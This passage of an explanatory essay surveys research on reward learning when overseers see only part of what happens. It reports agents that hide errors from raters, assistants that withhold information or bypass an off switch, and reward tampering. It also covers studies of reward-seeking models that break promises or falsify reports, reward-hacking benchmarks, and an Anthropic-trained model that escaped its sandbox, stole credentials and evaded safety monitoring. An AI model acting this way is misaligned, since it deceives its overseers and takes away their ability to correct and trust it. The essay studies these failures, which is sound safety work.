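RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3, so the expected overestimation, E⁺, is 1.5 for this agent, compared with 0 for the agent that logs its errors.

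A more suspicious rater would prevent it. If the rater gives a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, a silent log looks worse than an error message, and RLHF selects honest logging. But suspicion can cause the other failure. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the rater gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.9. The agent should now stop after the drivers, for a value of 1, but stopping produces the log that the rater distrusts, so the rater values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects an agent that tries the installation with full logging, even though it will almost certainly fail, because this shows the rater that the agent isn't hiding a failed attempt.

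In a second example, the agent installs Python and then may install the NumPy package, whose installer normally prints nothing when it succeeds. A trusting rater who sees no mention of NumPy in the log assumes that the installation worked, so the agent can skip NumPy and avoid the risk of a visible error. If the rater is distrustful, the agent prints a long, unwanted report.

These examples are deliberately tiny, and real raters don't compute expected returns, but there is also evidence from people. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

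### Taking the rater's beliefs into account

A learner that knows what the rater sees and how the rater interprets it can try to correct for the rater's partial view. When the rater praises what looks like a grasp, the learner can treat the praise as praise for grasping, since that is what the rater believes happened.

Lang and colleagues ask how much this could achieve with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater. The true return G affects the choices only through the rater's expected returns. Suppose some other function G′ satisfies

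Σ_s B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every observation sequence o

Then G + G′ leads to the same choices as G. Their second theorem states that the feedback determines G up to an added constant and any such G′ that is a sum of state rewards. The constant doesn't matter, because it changes every policy's value by the same amount. The set of these G′ is called the ambiguity, and more comparisons can't reduce it.

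Feedback in the CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the rater considers both equally likely. The true reward for each is 10, but the feedback would be identical if success with logging were worth 0 and success without it were worth 20, because the average is still 10. A learner that inferred 0 and 20 would value honest logging at 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 and hiding errors at 1 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 6 = 8, so it would hide errors despite having a perfect model of the rater.

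The NumPy example has none. Skipping NumPy and installing it silently produce the same log, so the rater's score for that log combines the values of both. But the states the agent passes through when it skips NumPy also appear in other logs that each have only one explanation, so the learner can work out the value of skipping from those. If the ambiguous log rates 4.5 higher than that value, and the rater gives a silent success a probability of 0.9, then a silent success is worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more than skipping.

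Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater. They fitted a reward to the rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences, then computed the best policy for that reward. In the table, "suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden CUDA failure, and "trust" is the probability the rater assigns to a silent NumPy success.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the rater's beliefs | Truly best |
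|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50%, suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA works 10%, suspicion 0.9 | Attempts CUDA openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy works 50%, trust 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Installs silently | Installs silently |
| NumPy works 50%, trust 0.1 | Prints a long report | Installs silently | Installs silently |

The correction fixed three of the four cases. Ambiguity explains the failure in the first row. Ambiguity was also present in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. Because the same equations produced both the rater and the correction, the experiment mainly confirms that the theory works as expected when its assumptions hold.

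They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the learned return. When there is ambiguity, using this model can lead to worse behaviour than maximising J_obs without the correction. In one of their examples, this happens with some functions that fit the feedback perfectly.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even when a rater sees everything in an environment, unlimited feedback from that environment alone can fit several reward functions. These may imply the same best actions there but different ones in an environment that works differently, so feedback from several environments can help tell them apart.

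### Beliefs about features

A log may have thousands of lines, and no rater has a probability for every sequence of events that might have produced it. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as how scary a story is or whether a program works. Each feature ω has a weight R_ω, which is how much the person likes it. The true return of a sequence s and the person's rating of an observation o are then

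G(s) = Σ_ω λ_ω(s) R_ω and G_O(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) R_ω

where λ_ω(s) is how strongly the feature is really present, and ε_ω(o) is how strongly the person believes it to be present.

In one example, the goal is to write stories for a child called Alice, who rates four of them:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
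| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply a weight of 2 for non-linear plots and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how Alice will rate any story whose features are known.

In general, the ratings determine the true return if the real features of every possible sequence are linear combinations of the feature beliefs that the person forms about the observations. Lang and Forré call such a model of the person complete.

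The model in another of their examples isn't complete. An evaluator rates programs and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. No rating then depends on vulnerabilities, so the data fit a reward function that encourages them just as well as one that penalises them. Adding one program with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices solves the problem. Suppose a working program is worth 3 and a vulnerability lowers its value by 10. The evaluator rates the new program at −7 and the one with the missed vulnerability at 3. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs about each program can subtract to find the penalty of 10 and correct the rating of 3 to −7.

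This is encouraging, because the evaluator only has to recognise vulnerabilities some of the time. But to apply the learned weights to a new program, the system needs that program's real features, including whether it has a vulnerability. Somebody or something other than the evaluator has to detect any vulnerability.

The learner also needs to know which features the person uses. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a larger model that "covers" the person's own, meaning it can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the person's model allows. If the larger model is also complete, it leads to the correct return function. But a larger model can have more ambiguity, so it may need more varied observations to be complete.

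They suggest using the internal features of a large AI model for this purpose. Research on language models has found that linear formulas can translate some of these features into concepts people understand, which is the kind of translation their theorem requires. The translation must also reproduce the person's mistaken beliefs. The proposal is preliminary and untested, and it faces the difficulty of finding a diamond in a learned world model.

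### When the learner has the limited view

Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that has to estimate the hidden state with an imperfect model. For their guarantees, they assume that the world has finitely many states, that its transition and observation probabilities have a particular exponential form, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume that the comparisons follow the same formula as in RLHF, with each recording valued using the beliefs that a perfect model of the world would give.

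They also make precise how quickly past hidden states must lose their influence. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, where 1 means that they are identical. Let κ_Φ be the same for the observation probabilities. The condition is

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

The expected error in the learner's beliefs then never exceeds c / (1 − α), where c is proportional to the error in the model. If κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, then α = 0.5 and the bound is 2c. If κ_P drops to 0.5, then α = 1.25 and the guarantee no longer applies. Less informative observations make the condition easier to meet, because they can't add much error to beliefs that barely respond to them. The learner's beliefs may therefore be stable but contain little information about the state.

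Their final bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people provide more. The second comes from the imperfect world model, and more comparisons don't remove it. The third comes from an adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the recordings are too similar. The bound assumes that the labels reflect correct beliefs about what happened, so it doesn't cover the robot hand.

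### Assistants that hide things from the person they help

In RLHF, the agent optimises a reward function that it treats as correct. In an assistance game, by contrast, a human and an assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows it, and the assistant accounts for its uncertainty when it acts. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether such an assistant would ever limit what the human sees.

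In their first example, the best assistant does the opposite and reveals its errors. The assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only when CUDA works, which raises the average to 0.5.

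Emmons and colleagues call an action interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the human strictly more information. They prove that if the assistant knows nothing the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies never uses interfering actions. They also identify three situations in which the assistant has a reason to interfere.

The first is when the assistant has private information. Suppose a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software. If it can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If two of five available versions are compatible, a random choice from the full list works 40% of the time, while any choice from the shortened list works.

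A human who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible, even though removing entries looks like withholding information. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. Interfering actions also become unnecessary if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages without penalty. They caution that people need time to read real messages and may misunderstand them.

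The second case is when the assistant wants to learn the human's preferences. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers that both use ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors, and it doesn't know which the human prefers. It can make one of the two options look like a graphics machine and watch which one the human picks. This is the best strategy if the human picks the more appealing option each time. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the human uses the choice to signal the preference, or if both sides can send messages freely.

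The third case is when the human makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better option, so its expected value is 4. The human chooses the better option with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in expected value between the options, so mistakes are more likely when the difference is small. The expected value of the human's choice is 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 with the summary and 0.5 × 1 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 7 × 0.999 = 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant gives the summary.

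The advantage is small and depends on this model of human error. In the model, people are careless about small differences, so hiding that a choice barely matters makes them more careful.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated an assistant that could hide products from a shopper. Each product had one quality that only the shopper could see and another that the assistant might know. Hiding a product conveyed what the assistant knew about it but kept the shopper from seeing the first quality. The assistant's incentive to hide products grew with the amount of private information it had.

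They use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world, only less certain ones. But RLHF raters usually don't know the policy, and the fake graphics machine would mislead a person who took it at face value. The assistant in these games at least shares the human's goal, though an observer who sees only that a system has hidden something can't tell whether the system does.

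### When the off switch is in less informed hands

Private information also affects whether an assistant lets a human switch it off. In the original 2017 off-switch game, an assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If the human is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, waiting is always at least as good as acting alone.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the assistant each know something the other doesn't. In their example, the assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a reward of 0.

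| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code on version 2.0, where the average payoff is 2, and block it on version 1.0, where the average is −1. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The optimal assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. It therefore bypasses the off switch for legacy code, even though it shares the human's goal and the human is perfectly rational.

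Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, the assistant can always defer to the human without reducing the payoff. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to defer. They also find cases where the assistant defers less when the human learns more, and cases where it defers less when it learns less itself. Allowing a limited amount of communication can also make the assistant defer less, even though extra information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff.

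These results assume a single decision, a human whose review doesn't reduce the payoff, and a payoff that the human and the assistant share. Under those assumptions, bypassing the off switch helps the human. But one reason to have an off switch is that the assistant may have learned the wrong goal, perhaps from people who mistook a hovering hand for a grasp. In that case the payoff isn't shared, and the same private information makes it harder for the human to know when to use the switch.

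## Language models that pursue what their grader rewards

Developers now train language models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task such as a programming exercise, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, another model or a person. If the tests are sound, a model whose goal is to write working programs will produce the same programs, and get the same scores, as one whose goal is to pass the tests.

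More training of this kind can't show which goal the model has, because both goals lead to the same scores. They call for different behaviour only where the grader makes mistakes. If the tests check just three inputs, a program that handles only those three gets full marks. When such cases occur during training, the scores favour the goal of passing tests, much as raters who see only a tidy log can favour an agent that hides its errors.

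### An agent that tests what its reward means

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent would investigate this ambiguity itself. In their example, a magic box displays a number that measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards all match both the number on the box and the number the camera read.

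In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter describe how the agent could test whether its reward matches the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It then remembers receiving the number on the paper as its reward, which is inconsistent with rewards matching the box. From then on, it tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

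The agent doesn't have to think this explanation likely in order to test it. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it writes a 1 on the paper. If rewards follow the camera, it can leave the paper in place and gain an extra 0.4 on every step. If they follow the box, it loses at most one step's reward. With probability p for the camera, the test is worthwhile when

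p × 1,000 × 0.4 > (1 − p) × 0.6

which holds for any p above about 0.15%. The chess player falsified its sensor to get convenient evidence about its judge. This agent does it to settle a real question about where its reward comes from.

Designers can't prevent this by sending clearer rewards. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent can always conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased its designers. This explanation fits every observation, as does the chess player's candidate utility function that values the sensor reading.

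The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and weighs the benefits of testing them against the downsides. It also assumes that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias towards the intended explanation, and that the test has only small downsides. The agent also needs a wide enough choice of actions to keep control of the signal afterwards, and the ability to outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

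### Reward as a cause of behaviour

The argument starts with an agent that plans to get reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doubts that training would produce one. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network to make actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, which were probably for recognising and carrying trash.

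The robot may later work out that the button changes it. But it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no motive to press it. It even has a reason not to, since rewarding itself for pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer puts trash away.

Turner argues that training can select for policies that get a lot of reward without making them pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but people mostly don't pursue it. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with it. If a robot gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms end up with the reward-maximising policy, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold for real agents. For example, an agent that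 tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

A commenter on the essay agrees that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but is more sceptical about the exceptions Turner describes, because training searches for policies with high reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, since AIXI is a reward maximiser by definition. Turner's disagreement with Cohen and colleagues is therefore mainly about which kind of agent training produces.

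Language models are a difficult case for Turner's argument. They are trained on a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner wrote in the 2022 essay that he hadn't yet analysed how this affects the argument. Turner has since withdrawn the argument that thoughts about reward would arise too late for training to strengthen them, because language models already have a concept of reward. If a model reasons about what the grader rewards and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning directly.

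A trained agent may also pursue something that is neither the designers' goal nor the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Designers can expose this mistake by moving the coin, but that wouldn't expose an agent that pursues reward, because it would still go to the coin. To detect such an agent, they would have to change what earns the reward, or what the agent believes earns it.

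### Teaching two copies opposite facts about the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI change the model's beliefs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition applies whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

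The simplest test for reward-seeking would be to tell the model in its prompt what the grader rewards. This sometimes works. When a user asked one model for a random odd number, and a stray block of text nearby described a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4. But other models recognised such prompts as tests, and one of them treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. A model that sides with the user because it expects that to score well would appear not to be reward-seeking.

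The researchers therefore train the belief into the model. They generate thousands of documents that treat an invented fact as true, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and fine-tune the model on them. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

Teaching a model one belief about what its grader prefers isn't enough to show whether it seeks the grader's approval. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts using them instead of loops. It may want to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a similar inference by a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning that an EU law favoured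 comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions.

The solution is to set the grader against someone else:

1. The researchers choose a feature f of the code, such as comprehensions, with an opposite, ¬f, such as loops.
2. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers f and another authority D prefers ¬f.
3. A second copy learns the reverse.
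4. Both copies write programs, and the researchers count how often each uses f.

The measure is then

grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate_f(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

In an idealised case, it separates the possible explanations like this:

| What the model does | Uses f when the grader prefers f | Uses f when the grader prefers ¬f | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
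| Follows the other authority | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Uses f out of habit | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The other authority is users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The law serves as a control because it has little to do with the model's situation. Besides comprehensions, the researchers use the choice between single and double quotation marks and how a program handles errors. All three are matters of style with no correct answer, so a model has little reason to prefer one option apart from its beliefs about which option each authority wants.

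A rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further, so for averages the paper compares log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)) for a rate R, which stretch the scale near both ends.

### What happened during one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained only for capabilities, not safety, so these are not the models OpenAI released. The experiment used 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions. Højmark and colleagues tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

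On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was in conflict with the users, the leadership or the EU law. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the late model hadn't just become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but smaller and less certain on the other two.

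The researchers also tested honesty, because it matters more than quotation marks. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that wanted honesty, and others described the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
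|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had read any of the documents, so that figure is less informative than it looks. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. It then mostly kept its promise, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

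This result is fairly strong evidence against the hope that a model which behaves honestly under a good grader has learned to value honesty. Changing only, or almost only, the late checkpoint's beliefs about the grader could make it honest or dishonest. The result doesn't show how large the effect would be after safety training, and it comes from a single run of one family of models.

To check the method on models whose disposition was already known, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that it hadn't learned its role well, partly because the original model already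 favoured the grader.

A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks by changing the tests. For each model, the researchers averaged the grader gap for comprehensions over the three opponents:

| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

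The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one trick. Redwood Research had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed a stronger tendency to cheat than Kimi K2.5.

A small gap would be harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers adjusted their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and models that could recall an invented fact when asked didn't always use it while coding. So a model with no gap might not be reward-seeking, or it might not be thinking about the grader's preferences. More capable models might also notice that someone has planted a belief in them.

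### How often models cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in how the score is measured. It is a strategy, whereas reward-seeking is a disposition, and a model can have either without the other. For example, a model may have learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without ever considering the grader, while a reward-seeker with a strict grader may never cheat. Benchmarks of reward hacking count instances of cheating, so they are only indirect evidence about what a model is trying to achieve.

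Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long tasks with tools, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, and recorded whether they took shortcuts like copying an answer from a file meant for the grader. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), seven agents built statistical models from data that contained a hidden shortcut. Judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking, and 76.1% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6.

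Much of this difference probably comes from what each benchmark counts. In one BaitBench task, each row of data belongs to some source, such as a customer, and the number to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is the row's features and b is an offset specific to the customer. Nobody can predict b from the features, but the same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up their earlier results. This gives a better score on the public test and fails on a hidden test with new customers. The judges counted it as reward hacking. But the agents' instructions told them to improve the public score, and someone who expected the same customers to return might reasonably do the same.

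That excuse is weaker in the half of the runs where the prompt warned against such shortcuts. The shortcut rate there was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts slightly more often after the warning. Prasad and colleagues also found that six of the seven agents usually recognised the problem in the runs where they cheated. So ignorance isn't the main explanation, though an agent can use a method it knows is dubious without caring about the grader.

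Thaman's results suggest that reinforcement learning contributes to cheating. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, but R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference, but it is consistent with the rising grader gap in the o3 run.

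Making the tasks harder to exploit, such as by restricting file access and checking each step, reduced the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models succeeded about as often as before. This precaution is useful and takes little effort, but it removes opportunities to cheat and may leave the models' disposition to cheat unchanged. When Thaman made the honest solutions harder without changing the available shortcuts, even the two Claude models with no recorded cheating began to cheat, at rates of 1.8% and 1.2%.

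*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects several higher figures. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Findings are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, but Rogero finds that their cheating is more sophisticated.

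### Gridworlds for language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, into text. Some of these puzzles have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which reflects what the designers want. The prompts gave the models the grid and the possible actions but no goal.

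One puzzle closely resembles the case of the robot that paints its camera lens blue. The agent should water tomatoes, but it can instead use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41. The highest possible observed reward is roughly 55, so it was far from exploiting the bucket fully. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it apparently didn't use the bucket, but it also watered few tomatoes.

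In another puzzle, a shortcut carries a penalty that affects the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. A reward-seeker that understood this would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. All four large models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. They therefore scored better on observed reward than on hidden reward, but showed no sign of responding to the supervisor.

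Behaviour that looks safe could also have the wrong cause. One puzzle tests whether an agent avoids a square that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking moved straight into the square and earned a high hidden reward, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In a boat race, the agent should complete laps, but its observed reward comes from crossing arrows in the right direction. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which hadn't trained on the puzzle, completed laps and earned only slightly more observed reward, 24.07, but a hidden reward of 48.42.

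The trained models settled on the first rewarding behaviour they found. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this in the supervisor puzzle but didn't prevent it. Giving credit to individual steps during training made no difference. This looks much more like Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever came before it, than like an agent working out how to control its reward. It is also a clear case of harmful behaviour without reward-seeking, so Turner's argument gives little reason to worry less about reward hacking.

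### A model trained where cheating paid

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic studied what happens when a much larger model, the size of Claude Opus, learns to cheat. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 80 of the company's own training environments, all of which they knew to be exploitable. They thought this plausibly resembled a real training run in which nobody had put much effort into preventing reward hacking.

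After learning to cheat in training, the model did worse things in tests. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answers. It attacked even after describing the systems as real. Before this training, it had never carried out an unauthorised attack. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, to give advice on biological weapons if a grader rewarded it, and to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

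The model's written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or scoring well. Where there was no clear grader, or no high-scoring way to misbehave, the model appeared to behave well, so ordinary tests gave little sign that anything was wrong. The o3 results would lead one to expect this, since a reward-seeking model's good behaviour depends on what it predicts will score well.

The researchers recommend searching training environments for weaknesses, monitoring what the model does in them, and using inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so that a model that does this is still following instructions. Rogero describes an earlier Anthropic study in which inoculation prompting worked better than training on human feedback, which removed bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from complex tasks. Inoculation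 prompting has known gaps, and nobody understands well why it works. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also help, but when developers penalise what the monitor finds, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

These results support the claim that reinforcement learning can produce models that care about their grader, at least where cheating is rewarded. That is a problem for any strong version of Turner's view, but the essay's own criterion is narrower. An agent meets it if it reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. In the test with the promise, the model broke its word to finish its task, so the test didn't separate reward from finishing the task. The model that answered 4 did give up its task for the grader, but the researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, and one example can't show a reliable preference.

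Cohen and colleagues' prediction has partial support. A model that tampers with its reward function has taken one of the steps they describe, but the agent they predict also plans to keep control of the signal far into the future. The Anthropic researchers found no evidence that their model wanted reward beyond the current episode or tried to preserve itself. A model that cares only about its score in the current episode has little reason to guard the camera after the episode ends.

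## A fitness assistant rewarded by sensor readings

Human graders often score a system's advice before anyone has followed it. An expert might approve an exercise programme without seeing whether it makes anyone fitter. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call this "human prejudgement" and propose rewarding agents for the measured consequences of their actions instead.

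Their main reason is that prejudgement limits what an agent can learn. If experts underrate a strategy, it scores badly and the agent drops it, whereas an agent that learns from the world can still discover that strategy. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system.

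Silver and Sutton call a reward "grounded" when it comes from the agent's environment. A health assistant's reward could be based on resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor's on exam results, and a science agent's on carbon dioxide levels. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton list many other possible signals, including profit, likes and power.

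An agent that only ever pursued one of these signals would be hard to direct, so they sketch a scheme with two levels:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and turns the relevant measurements into a single reward.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase this reward, perhaps over months.
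4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the network accordingly.

The lower level optimises the measurements and the upper level optimises the user's feedback, so a few reports from the user could guide a lot of learning.

### Walking, knitting and pills

Suppose the network starts with a simple daily reward:

r = w₁(70 − H) + w₂S + w₃K

H is resting heart rate in beats per minute, S is hours of sleep, and K is the step count from a wristband, in thousands. Each weight starts at 1. Suppose the wristband counts arm movements from knitting as steps.

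| Recommendation | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps recorded | Reward | Reward if w₃ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 6 | 4,000 | 10 | 6 |
| Walks and an earlier bedtime | 66 | 7 | 9,000 | 20 | 11 |
| Knitting | 70 | 6 | 24,000 | 30 | 6 |
| A drug that slows the heart | 54 | 6 | 4,000 | 26 | 22 |
| A sedative | 70 | 10 | 4,000 | 14 | 10 |

Only the walks and the earlier bedtime make the user fitter, but the assistant recommends knitting. It can learn to do this by trial and error, without intending to cheat.

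After a month, the user still gets out of breath on the stairs and complains. The system cuts the weight on steps to zero, so knitting no longer earns extra reward, but the drug now earns the most.

No weights make walking the best choice. For each reading, walking gains a quarter of what one of the three tricks gains, so its total gain is a quarter of the sum of the tricks' gains. If that sum is positive, the best trick gains at least a third of it, which is more than walking does. If the sum is zero or negative, doing nothing is at least as good as walking.

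Silver and Sutton's network could be more sophisticated than a weighted sum. It could reward the assistant only when all three readings improve, though knitting, the drug and the sedative together would still improve all three. It also receives the assistant's conversations with the user, so it could learn to penalise recommending pills. Feedback can therefore correct many faults that the user notices.

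It can't give back the lost month, undo a dependence on sedatives, or repair a fault that the user doesn't notice. Like a rater who sees only a tidy log, a user who is delighted to see 24,000 steps on a chart may report being very satisfied, and the system could then increase the weight on steps.

### Two meanings of "grounded"

In Silver and Sutton's sense, a reward is grounded if events in the world cause it. In the other sense, an evaluation is grounded if it tracks the outcomes the designer or user cares about. The step count from knitting is grounded only in the first sense. Real movements caused it, just as real paint caused the blue picture from the robot's camera, but it doesn't track fitness.

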